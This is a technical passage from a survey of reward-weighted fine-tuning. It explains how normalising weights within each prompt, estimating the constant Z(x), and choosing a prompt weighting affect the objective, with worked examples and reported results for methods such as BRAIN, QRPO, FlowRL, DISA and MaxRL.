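### A softmax over samples of the same context

If the trainer has several outputs for the same context, no fitted baseline is necessary. With K outputs, the weight of output i is

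wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / [exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_K/β)]

This formula is the softmax, so the weights add up to 1 for every context, and any constant added to all K rewards cancels. MPO also normalises within each state. It trains a function that predicts the return of any action in that state, so it can compare several actions without the robot carrying them out.

A softmax over a batch of samples from different contexts uses the same formula but doesn't normalise each context. It divides all weights by a single sum, which leaves the mix of contexts as it was. The difference is visible in the example, with one sample of each output and β = 1:

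| Method | A, reward 5 | A, reward 6 | B, reward 1 | B, reward 3 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the mixed batch | 26% | 70% | 0.5% | 3% | 96% |
| Mean subtracted, then softmax over the batch | 11% | 31% | 7% | 51% | 42% |
| Separate softmax for each context | 13% | 37% | 6% | 44% | 50% |

The ratio between the two weights within each context is the same in all three rows, so checking which output the method prefers in a single context would not reveal how the rows differ.

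Published formulas can also leave it unclear whether rewards are normalised within each context. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) write the weight for reward-weighted regression as an exponential divided by a constant Z, without indicating whether Z depends on the prompt. They explain in the appendix that they compute the softmax separately for each prompt.

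They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, on prompts naming animals. The three tasks rewarded small file size, large file size and a high predicted aesthetic score. In every round of reward-weighted regression, they generated 10,000 images, or about 25 per prompt for the two file-size tasks and 222 per prompt for the aesthetic task. A second version kept only the best tenth of the images for each prompt, which also gives every prompt the same weight. The two versions performed about equally well, and both did clearly worse on all three tasks than denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), the policy-gradient method that the paper introduces.

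This result is little evidence about normalisation, because Black and colleagues did not compare separate softmaxes with a mixed one. Reward-weighted regression also had other disadvantages. The training loss of a diffusion model is only a bound on the log-likelihood, so the usual justification for the weights doesn't apply. DDPO also collected new images after every 256 samples. More frequent sampling improved reward-weighted regression up to a point, but never enough to match DDPO. The softmax also favoured high-reward images only mildly. If Black and colleagues applied it directly to the aesthetic scores, which range from 1 to 10, an image that scored one point higher got only 1.22 times as much weight.

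### Normalising with few samples

A softmax divides by the sum of the weights in a sample, which only estimates Z(x). With small samples, part of the original problem remains, in a form that depends on the type of weight.

With right-or-wrong filtering, the trainer can average the loss over the correct answers to each prompt. A prompt then has a weight of 1 if at least one of its K answers is correct, and 0 otherwise. Its expected weight is

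1 − (1 − p)^K

where p is the pass rate. With four samples, this is almost 1 for a pass rate of 90% and 0.19 for a pass rate of 5%. The easier prompt still counts 5.4 times as much as the harder one, compared with 18 times before normalisation. More samples reduce the gap:

| Samples per prompt | Weight ratio, pass rates of 90% and 5% | Weight ratio, pass rates of 90% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 90 |
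| 4 | 5.4 | 25 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 64 | 1.04 | 2.1 |

This affects only how much each prompt counts. Whenever a prompt has a correct answer, its accepted answers still follow the tilted conditional.

Exponential weights have the opposite problem with few samples. They are never zero, so the softmax still gives every prompt a total weight of exactly 1, but the policy learns the wrong distribution over outputs. With one sample per prompt, the weight is 1 whatever the reward, and the policy imitates the data. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 4, the data policy gives the better answer 20% of the time, and the tilted conditional gives it 50% of the time. A policy trained on repeated groups of four samples learns to give it 38% of the time, which rises to 47% with groups of 16. Small groups therefore keep the policy closer to the data policy than the chosen temperature implies.

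Sometimes a trainer can get more rewards per context without running more experiments. The path of a thrown ball doesn't depend on where the target is, so Kupcsik and colleagues could score a single throw against many targets. This improved the final policies that contextual REPS learned in their simulation.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers of language models often train a reward model on human comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability

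1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]))

Comparisons constrain only the differences between rewards, so they cannot determine the constant c(x) that the reward model adds to all rewards for prompt x. That constant depends on the model's starting parameters, regularisation and what the model learned from other prompts.

A reward model may score two answers to one prompt 3 and 4, and two answers to another 0 and 1, even if people are equally satisfied with both pairs. With β = 1 and no normalisation, the first prompt would then count 20 times as much as the second. Normalising rewards within each prompt removes this arbitrary factor.

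A separate softmax for each prompt cancels c(x) exactly. A fitted baseline cancels c(x) only as far as it can reproduce it, which may be difficult if c(x) varies irregularly between prompts. Raw rewards don't work as weights, even if the trainer divides them by their sum for each prompt, because adding a constant to the rewards still changes the answers' relative weights. Comparison-based rewards therefore need exponential weights or a method that uses only the ranking of answers to a prompt, such as keeping the best one.

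The constant is not a problem for some reward models based on human feedback. In the handover experiment, the predicted preferences also depended only on differences in reward, but people could compare handovers made at different hand speeds, which relates rewards across contexts. They also gave some ratings on an absolute scale. Reward models for language could use similar data, although comparing answers to two unrelated prompts may not mean much.

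### When all outputs are about equally good

On some prompts, all outputs are about equally good, so most of the variation in reward is grader noise. Normalisation gives such a prompt as much weight as one where the choice of output matters. One objection is therefore that normalisation trains the model on noise, and that exponential weights make this worse by favouring outputs that got a high reward by chance. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of β, a large weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample 37% of its size. With a standard deviation of 2β, the figure is 2%.

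Part of this objection applies only to methods that also divide rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. Suppose two answers have rewards of 0.500 and 0.501. With β = 1, a softmax gives each almost exactly 50% of the weight, and subtracting the mean first changes nothing. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the rewards become −1 and 1, and the weights become 12% and 88%. The division magnifies a meaningless difference, and both a softmax and a baseline work without it.

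Noise that is unrelated to the output also averages out over many samples. The tilted conditional then equals the data policy, so training on the prompt pulls the model towards what it already does. KL-regularised reinforcement learning has the same target when no output is better than another. Such prompts still make learning slower and less precise on other prompts that share the model's parameters.

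Exponential weights favour outputs with more variable rewards, so noise biases the policy when some outputs' rewards vary more than others'. Kupcsik and colleagues warn that this can make policies risk-seeking when each weight is based on a single attempt. A baseline that depends only on the context cannot correct this, because it is the same for every output in that context.

Averaging the reward over several attempts before exponentiating helps. *Model-based Contextual Policy Search for Data-Efficient Generalization of Robot Skills* (Kupcsik, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2015) uses a learned simulation of the robot to generate these attempts. The earlier throwing experiment used the same approach and needed 30 to 40 real throws, while contextual REPS without a learned simulation needed at least 5,000. The simulation also provides extra training data, so this difference doesn't measure the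 effect of averaging alone.

The leftover factor in advantage-weighted regression, exp(σ²/2β²), gives more weight to contexts where rewards vary more. This can help when some outputs really are better, because the choice of output matters more in those contexts, but if the variation comes from an inconsistent grader, the factor favours the noisiest contexts. A trainer who scores each output only once can't distinguish these cases from the rewards alone.

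A separate softmax for each prompt also gives full weight to prompts on which every answer is wrong. Training then reinforces all the failed answers equally, whereas filtering would leave the prompt out. Reinforcing these answers could slow down learning from other prompts. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a model to make images that match their prompts. The original model never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", and they attribute the later improvement on these to what the model learned from easier ones. A trainer can skip prompts whose answers all have the same reward, but this changes the distribution of prompts, and the hardest ones drop out most often.

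## Estimating a normalising constant for each prompt

With a handful of answers per prompt, a softmax gives only a rough estimate of Z(x). Other methods improve this estimate, change the reward so that Z(x) is known in advance, or train a network to predict Z(x). The accuracy needed depends on the loss.

### How errors in Z(x) affect the policy

In a weighted log-likelihood, an error in Z(x) changes how much the prompt counts, but not the best distribution over its answers.

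Other methods fit log-probabilities by regression. With weights exp(r/β), the logarithm of the tilted conditional is log q(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x), so the trainer can minimise the squared difference

( log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log q(y|x) − r(x,y)/β )²

Here a wrong constant changes the policy itself, because the target probabilities no longer add up to 1. In the two-answer example with weights of 1 and 4, the correct constant of 1.6 gives each answer a target of 0.5. A constant of 3.2 gives each a target of 0.25. No policy can meet both targets, and the best fit on samples from the data policy gives A 0.28 and B 0.72. With a constant of 0.8, the best fit gives A 0.64 and B 0.36.

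The regression is much less sensitive to errors in log Z(x) when the answers come from the current policy and the trainer treats them as fixed while computing the gradient. An error of η then adds 2η times the average gradient of log π(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same for any constant, although a poor constant makes individual updates noisier.

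### Estimates from the current policy

Distributional policy gradients train a language model to match a tilted distribution. The original algorithm had only one target, so the normalising constant Z was a single number that the learning rate could absorb. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extended the algorithm to a separate target for each context. Its loss is the cross-entropy between the tilted conditional distribution and the policy, averaged over contexts, without the factor Z(x) that plain reward weighting would add.

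Their weights are 1 for outputs that meet a requirement and 0 for the rest, so Z(x) is the original model's pass rate. In every round, the algorithm draws M outputs per context from the current policy and estimates

Ẑ(x) = average of q(y|x) w(x,y) / π(y|x)

It then weights each output by the ratio q(y|x)w(x,y)/π(y|x), divided by Ẑ(x). The estimate Ẑ(x) becomes more precise as training proceeds. Once the policy equals the tilted conditional, the ratio is the same for every sample, so one sample is enough to compute the normalising constant exactly. In the two-answer example, the ratios are then 0.8 × 1/0.5 and 0.2 × 4/0.5, which both equal 1.6.

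Korbak and colleagues compared this algorithm with a version that replaces Ẑ(x) by one running average for all contexts. That version has the same mix of contexts as plain reward weighting, so the comparison isolates the effect of the constant better than the experiments with baselines do. They ran it on three kinds of task:

- **Translation:** a small model, T5, had to write numbers as digits when translating English sentences into French. The share of translations that did so rose from 0.6% to about 70% with separate constants, which did far better than the shared constant.
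- **Summarisation:** T5 had to mention at least four named entities, all of which had to occur in the source article. Only the version with separate constants steadily approached the target distribution. With a shared constant, the model did worse on every measure, and its divergence from the target began to rise again after about 500 of 1,000 epochs.
- **Code:** GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, had to write Python functions that compile or that follow the style guide. The share that compiled rose from about 40% to about 65%, and the shared constant did almost as well.

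Korbak and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on code to Z(x), which varied less relative to its mean between function signatures than between news articles. A single constant was therefore a better approximation for code. The decomposition of the weighted loss predicts this, although the tasks also used different models.

The estimate is poor when success is rare. If a sentence has a pass rate of 0.6%, 32 samples have only an 18% chance of including a success, so the sentence usually drops out of the update, as it would with filtering. The policy can still learn to write digits from other sentences, which raises the success rate on this sentence in later rounds. Korbak and colleagues used 32 samples per context for translation and summarisation and 64 for code.

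### Self-normalised weights and a baseline

*BRAIN* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) also trains a policy to match the tilted conditional, but without estimating Z(x) separately. For each prompt, it samples n answers and weights them by the softmax of their rewards. If the samples come from a later policy instead of the original model, each weight also includes the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

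A softmax gives every answer a positive weight, so training raises the probability of bad answers as well as good ones. BRAIN therefore subtracts a second weight from each answer's softmax weight. This second weight is π(y|x) divided by the answer's probability under the sampling policy, rescaled so that the second weights also add up to 1. Suppose the current policy produces three copies of answer A, each with weight 1 before rescaling, and one copy of answer B, with weight 4. The softmax weights are 0.14 for each A and 0.57 for B. Because the samples come from the current policy, the second weights are all 0.25. Subtracting them leaves −0.11 for each A and 0.32 for B, so training now lowers the probability of A.

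The subtraction also removes a bias caused by small samples. In the earlier calculation, a plain softmax over groups of four taught the policy to give the better answer 38% of the time instead of 50%. Pandey and colleagues prove that their loss is the average KL divergence between the two sets of weights, and that it reaches zero only when the policy equals the tilted conditional. For a policy that gives each answer 50% of the time, the second set of weights matches the softmax in groups of any size. BRAIN needs at least two answers per prompt, because with one answer both weights are 1 and their difference is zero.

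Pandey and colleagues tested BRAIN on summaries of Reddit posts and on conversations in which the model should be helpful and harmless. The entries are the percentages of outputs that scored higher than the reference output under the reward model used in training:

| Version | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| BRAIN | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Baseline without rescaling | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| No baseline | 61.1 | 58.3 |

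All three versions rescale the reward weights within each prompt, so the mix of prompts explains little of the drop of more than 30 points. Per-prompt normalisation alone can therefore give poor results, even with 32 answers per prompt. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to the variance of the gradient.

They also compared BRAIN with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO is a special case of BRAIN with two answers per prompt and all the reward weight on the better one. When both methods trained on samples from the original model, scored by the same reward model, DPO reached 87.4% on conversations. Replacing the all-or-nothing weight with a softmax raised this to 89.2%, then comparing all 32 answers at once raised it to 93.3%, and finally drawing new samples during training raised it to 95.4%. When a separate language model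 judged the answers, DPO scored 66.7% and BRAIN 74.4%. BRAIN's performance stopped improving at about eight answers per prompt.

### Normalisation within a batch

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, try to estimate Z(x) with as little as one answer per prompt. (The paper later appeared under the title *RLHF in an SFT Way*.) In the 2025 version, they reuse the answers to the other prompts in the batch. For prompt xᵢ, they calculate

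Ẑ(xᵢ) = Σⱼ q(yⱼ|xᵢ) exp(r(xᵢ,yⱼ)/β)

where the sum runs over all answers in the batch. The weight of the prompt's own answer is its term in this sum divided by the total.

This gives each prompt its own constant, unlike a softmax over a mixed batch. But the original model would almost never give one prompt's answer in response to another, so the terms for other prompts' answers are usually negligible. If the prompt's own answer has a log-probability of −100 and the others are at −300 or below, the weight stays very close to 1 even if the rewards differ by 10 with β = 1. The normalisation removes the differences between prompts, but it also removes the effect of the reward, leaving ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

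Rewards can matter if the batch contains several answers to the same prompt. The formula still multiplies each exponentiated reward by q(y|x), the answer's probability under the original model, and these probabilities may differ far more than the rewards do. With log-probabilities of −100 and −150, rewards of 1 and 3, and β = 1, the first answer gets almost all the weight although the second has the higher reward. Du and colleagues assume that every answer in the batch was equally likely to have been sampled, which would make the factor q(y|x) appropriate. If the answers come from the original model, however, this factor counts their original probability twice.

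### Rewards with a known constant

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's answers, so it depends on those answers only through the distribution of their rewards. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) therefore change the rewards so that their distribution is known. They estimate that if rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β were 0.1, a reasonable direct estimate of Z(x) would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. The average would then depend mainly on rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which practically never turn up in a sample.

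QRPO replaces the reward of an answer by its quantile, the fraction of the original model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that beats 90% of these reference answers has a reward of 0.9, for example. If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference answers are uniform between 0 and 1, because by definition half of them lie below 0.5, 90% below 0.9, and so on. The constant is therefore

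Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β (exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, the normalising constant is about 2,203 for every prompt. The best answer's probability is multiplied by exp(10)/2,203, or about 10, while a median answer keeps only 7% of its original probability. Only answers above the 77th percentile become more likely. QRPO puts this constant into the squared regression loss and can train on individual answers from any source.

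Quantile rewards make Z the same for every prompt, so they would also prevent plain exponential weighting from changing the mix of prompts. However, they discard the size of reward differences and, like dividing by the standard deviation, can magnify grader noise on prompts whose answers are all about equally good.

The trainer also has to estimate the quantiles. With 20 reference answers, the estimate for an answer at the 90th percentile has a standard error of 0.067. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives an error of 0.67 in log-probability, or about a factor of two in probability. Matrenok and colleagues found that more reference answers improved performance.

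The formula for Z doesn't hold for right-or-wrong rewards. At a pass rate p, every correct answer has a quantile of 1 and every wrong answer has a quantile of 1 − p, so Z depends on p. With β = 0.1, a correct answer counts about 8,100 times as much as a wrong one at a pass rate of 90%, but only 2.7 times as much at 10%. Quantile rewards would therefore push the policy least on hard problems. Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate version for rewards with few possible values. It calculates the constant directly from those values but does not change the quantiles.

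Their main coding test used LeetCode problems, with the share of test cases passed as the reward. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model passed the following percentages on average:

| Training | Test cases passed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.9 ± 0.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8 ± 1.1 |
| SimPO, a variant of preference training | 22.3 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, regression on reward differences | 26.1 ± 1.8 |
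| DPO | 30.2 ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7 ± 1.0 |

DPO and REBEL compare two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels and does not need to be estimated. QRPO's lead of 2.5 points over DPO suggests that absolute scores contain useful information that pairwise comparisons lose. However, the results do not include QRPO's regression with an estimated Z(x), so they do not show how much the exact constant helps.

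### Learning Z(x) with the policy

The squared loss above is called trajectory balance in work on generative flow networks, which are models trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied it to mathematical reasoning and programming. A three-layer network predicts log Z(x) from the language model's representation of the prompt. This network and the language model train on the same loss, using eight answers per prompt. Zhu and colleagues normalise the rewards for each prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and they use β = 1/15.

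The learned value is not an independent estimate of Z(x). For a given policy, the value that minimises the loss on that policy's own answers is

log Z(x) − KL(π‖t)

The learned estimate of log Z(x) is too low until the policy reaches the tilted conditional t. At the start of training, the policy equals the original model and the mean normalised reward is zero, so the best prediction is zero for every prompt, although the true log Z(x) for a prompt with a 50% pass rate is about 14.3. Any differences between an untrained network's predictions for different prompts are pure noise at this stage. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that the learned constant behaved largely as noise for much of training, and proposes a version without it, whose gradients are about the same size as GRPO's.

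In practice, Zhu and colleagues also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, because long answers otherwise cause very large gradients. With this division, the constant no longer cancels from the expected update, even when the answers come from the current policy. Adding η to the prediction adds 2η times the gradient of the average of 1/length, so a larger constant pushes the policy towards longer answers and a smaller one does the opposite.

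Dividing by length also makes the target hard to reach. At a pass rate of 50%, correct and wrong answers have normalised rewards of 1 and −1. The loss would reach zero only if their average log-probability ratios per token differed by 30. The actual ratios are probably much closer together, so the reward term would dominate and the update would be similar to an ordinary policy gradient.

Zhu and colleagues report the following average accuracies on six mathematical benchmarks, in per cent:

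| Model | Untrained | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 |

FlowRL also did best on three programming benchmarks, and a language model judge rated its solutions more varied. The ablations in the main experiments vary the temperature and the correction for answers from an older policy. Without that correction, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. These ablations do not separate the benefit of the learned constant from that of the other changes to the loss.

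### Fitting Z(x) first and freezing it

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, object to learning the policy and the normalising constant together. An error in the estimated constant enters the policy's gradient through the shared loss, and the trainer has no separate measure of the estimate's quality. The true constant, Z(x), depends only on the original model and the reward, so the trainer can estimate it before reinforcement learning begins.

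DISA samples eight answers per prompt from a much larger model with 235 billion parameters. It multiplies each answer's exponentiated reward by the ratio of the answer's probability under the original model to its probability under the larger one, then averages the results. DISA trains a small network to predict the logarithm of this average from the prompt, then freezes the network and uses its predictions in the trajectory-balance loss.

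Wang and colleagues prove that with an exact constant, the tilted conditional is the only minimum of the loss, whichever policy supplies the answers, as long as that policy can produce every answer. If the constant has an error that depends only on the prompt, and the answers come from the current policy, the gradient is still zero at the tilted conditional, but the loss may be lower elsewhere. In their counterexample, the target probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the error in log Z is −2. The loss is 4 at the target but 3.63 for a policy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the constant has such an error and the answers come from a different, fixed policy, the gradient at the tilted conditional is generally not zero. The proofs cover the loss without division by length.

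This guarantee also weakens the argument about coupling. If the trainer samples answers from the current policy and does not divide by length, an error in the constant adds noise but no bias, whether or not the constant is frozen. Freezing should matter more when the answers come from an older policy, as they usually do after the first update on a batch.

The average accuracies on six mathematical benchmarks were:

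| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GSPO | FlowRL | DISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 | 32.8 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.7 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 65.5 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects for older samples at the level of whole answers. DISA's leads over FlowRL, 0.3 and 0.7 points, are too small to establish an advantage. In a separate comparison with supervised fine-tuning, the paper gives DISA's average on Qwen3-4B as 61.3%, not 65.5%, a discrepancy larger than either lead. DISA retained more variety than FlowRL. A language model scored DISA's variety at 3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for FlowRL and 3.90 for the untrained model. However, the scoring instructions assume 16 answers per problem, and Wang and colleagues supplied eight.

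The source of the answers used to estimate Z(x) mattered much more. When a four-billion-parameter model replaced the large one, the average on Qwen3-4B fell from 65.5% to 37.1%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noisier estimates. The separate quality check that motivates DISA, the small network's error on held-out prompts, did not reveal this problem. The error was similarly low in both cases because it measures how well the network reproduces the estimates, not whether they are right.

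Even a strong model may give poor estimates for long answers. If the original model assigns each token of a 2,000-token answer 10% less probability than the larger model does, the ratio for the whole answer is about 10⁻⁹². The average is correct over infinitely many samples, but with eight it can be far too low. Wang and colleagues compared smaller samples with a pool of 32 answers and found little improvement beyond eight. The pool came from the same large model, so this test could not detect answers that the original model often gives and the larger one rarely does.

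### Samples, bias and cost

| Method | Answers needed | Remaining bias | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distributional policy gradients | 32 or 64 per prompt in each round | Prompts without a success drop out of the update | New samples in every round |
| BRAIN | At least 2 per prompt; little gain beyond 8 | None at the optimum if the policy can match the target | Scoring groups of answers and resampling |
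| In-batch normalisation | 1 per prompt | Weights close to 1 whatever the reward | Scoring every answer against every prompt in the batch |
| QRPO | 1 training answer per prompt, plus reference answers | Errors in the quantiles; the size of reward differences is lost | Generating and scoring reference answers before training |
| FlowRL | 8 per prompt in each step | The learned constant depends on the current policy | A small extra network |
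| DISA | 8 per prompt from a larger model, then 8 in each step | Depends on how well the larger model covers the original model's answers | About 136,000 answers from the larger model for 17,000 mathematical prompts |

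## Which objective each weighting of prompts optimises

Methods that balance prompts or estimate Z(x) assume that a prompt's weight in training should not depend on how well the model already does on it. Whether this is right depends on what the trainer wants to maximise. If the aim is the highest average pass rate, raising the pass rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 6% is worth the same as raising it on an easy one from 94% to 95%. If the aim is the highest average logarithm of the pass rate, the gain on the hard prompt is worth 17 times as much.

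### From weights to objectives

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms perform gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over prompts when rewards are right-or-wrong and the trainer samples fresh answers for every update. Here p is the model's current pass rate on a prompt and h is an increasing function. The gradient for one prompt is h′(p)∇p, so h′(p) is that prompt's weight.

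The pass rate is the sum of π(y|x) over all correct answers. Because the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

∇p = average over sampled answers of r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x)

An update that weights each answer by its raw reward follows this gradient, so h(p) = p. If the trainer averages ∇log π over the correct answers only, this divides the result by p. The update becomes ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a right-or-wrong reward. The subtraction does not change the expected update, because the answers come from the current policy. The division gives ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. With many samples per prompt, the weights are:

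| Update | h(p) | Weight h′(p) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over correct answers | log p | 1/p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Division by standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Division by variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 21 | 4 | 21 |

Raw rewards give ∇p a constant weight, which is consistent with the excess of easy prompts in filtered data. Since ∇p = p∇log p, a weight of 1 on ∇p is a weight of p on ∇log p, the average gradient of the correct answers. With fresh samples, this gives easy prompts exactly the extra weight needed to maximise average accuracy. Equal weighting is therefore wrong for that objective, which is why it earned less reward than plain weighting when two prompts shared one parameter.

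Maximising the average of log p, where p is the pass rate on a prompt, maximises the probability that a model would solve every prompt if it attempted each one once. A model with pass rates of 90% and 10% on two prompts has an average accuracy of 50% but only a 9% chance of solving both. A model with 40% on each has a lower average accuracy but a 16% chance of solving both, so its average log p is higher.

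GRPO's weight on ∇p, shown in the table, is largest for very hard and very easy prompts. But ∇p itself shrinks near p = 0 and 1, because it equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong answers. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) therefore also correctly describes GRPO as focusing on prompts of intermediate difficulty. With the p(1 − p) factor included, the weights at p = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05 for raw rewards; 0.22, 0.5 and 0.22 for GRPO; and 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 for log p, the only one of the three that gives hard prompts the largest weight.

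### What a finite sample changes

With M answers per prompt, the average over correct answers has an expected value of ∇log p if at least one answer is correct, and otherwise the prompt drops out. As with normalisation within each prompt, this leaves a factor of 1 − (1 − p)^M, so the expected weight on ∇p is

(1 − (1 − p)^M) / p

At p = 0.05, a prompt's weight is 1 with one sample, 3.7 with four, 11.2 with 16 and 19.2 with 64, and it approaches 20 as the number of samples grows. To follow the gradient of log p exactly, Davis and Recht suggest sampling until a fixed number of answers are correct, which takes many samples on hard prompts.

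If a method's weights depend only on whether an answer is correct and how many of the other answers are correct, the prompt's weight is the difference between the weights of a correct and a wrong answer, averaged over the possible numbers of other correct answers. With many samples, a separate softmax for each prompt therefore optimises the average of log Z(x), where Z(x) = 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1)p and p is the probability of a correct answer to prompt x. At a low temperature, log Z(x) is almost log p plus a constant, and at a high temperature it is almost proportional to p. The temperature therefore also sets how strongly the softmax favours hard prompts.

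### Fresh samples and fixed datasets

These results describe single updates on fresh samples. A trainer who filters answers once and fits the policy to them until convergence optimises a different objective. Let p₀(x) be the pass rate of the policy that produced the data, and let π_c be the current policy's distribution over correct answers. The probability of a correct answer is p(x) times its probability under π_c, so fitting the filtered dataset maximises the average over prompts of

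p₀(x) [ log p(x) − KL(t‖π_c) ]

apart from a constant. At the start of training, the KL term is zero and has no gradient. What remains is p₀∇log p, which equals ∇p, so the initial update is the same as for raw rewards. After that, the two methods diverge. Suppose the data policy had pass rates of 90% and 10% on two prompts, and training has raised the second to 80%. With fresh samples, the weight on the second prompt's ∇log p would now be 0.8, but in the fixed dataset it is still 0.1. The KL term also holds the policy to the mix of correct answers in the dataset, whereas h(p) depends only on their total probability.

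Collecting the same number of correct answers for every problem replaces p₀(x) with a constant. Training on this balanced dataset therefore optimises log p throughout, together with the KL term.

### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that log p is the better objective. Supervised learning trains a classifier to maximise the log-probability of the right label. In their view, researchers maximise expected reward instead only because they cannot differentiate through a sampled chain of reasoning. Their method, MaxRL, starts from the expansion

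log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, so pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) also gives this decomposition. Using raw rewards keeps only the pass@1 term. Averaging over the correct answers in a group of M keeps exactly the first M terms, so increasing M changes the objective as well as reducing noise.

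MaxRL subtracts the prompt's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. If one answer in 16 is correct, MaxRL gives it a weight of 15 and each wrong answer −1, while GRPO gives 3.9 and −0.26. If 15 of the 16 are correct, MaxRL gives each correct answer 0.07 and the wrong one −1, while GRPO gives 0.26 and −3.9.

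Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where the exact log objective can be computed for comparison. They trained a standard network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 for the right label. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary supervised training. Training with raw rewards made no meaningful progress from the low starting pass rate.

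Three further tests used tasks where the exact objective is out of reach:

- **Mazes:** a network with about three million parameters learned from a million different mazes, with 4 to 128 attempts at each. MaxRL with 4 attempts did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. (RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts and does not divide, so its objective is average accuracy.)
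- **Repeated training on a small dataset:** a model with 360 million parameters went through the GSM8K problems up to 50 times. RLOO and GRPO reached their highest accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower at first, overtook them at around 30 passes and reached a higher peak. RLOO and GRPO also lost much of the original model's pass@k.
- **Larger language models:** Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematical problems, with 16 answers per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's accuracy with one attempt was similar to GRPO's or better. Its pass@k exceeded both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of eight comparisons.

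In the last test, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO when a perfect checker chose from several generated answers. Such checkers exist for formal proofs and some programming tasks. A user who reads only one answer gets the smaller gain in single-attempt accuracy.

### Starting pass rates

Heckel and colleagues tested several weightings that favour hard prompts. Linear-R uses the same weights as MaxRL when a prompt has at least one correct answer. When it has none, MaxRL skips the update, while Linear-R gives every answer a weight of −1. Sqrt-R weights each prompt by 1/(p√(1 − p)), which also rises for very easy prompts. Plateau-R matches GRPO above a pass rate of 50%. Below that, its prompt weight multiplied by p(1 − p) is constant.

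The benefit depended on how well the model did before training:

| Task and model | Starting accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.5% | About 80% with the hard-prompt weightings, 74% with GRPO or RLOO |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | Plateau-R slightly ahead of GRPO |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38% | 53–56% with every method |
| DAPO-math, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 30% | About 50% with every method |

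On the puzzles, all methods performed about equally well for the first 150 to 200 updates. GRPO and RLOO then stopped improving, while the hard-prompt weightings kept improving. At update 220, many puzzles still had low pass rates. On MATH, almost no problems had a low but non-zero pass rate by update 90, so extra weight on such problems could have little effect. Three runs of Linear-R on the puzzles gave similar results, so chance is unlikely to explain the six-point gap.

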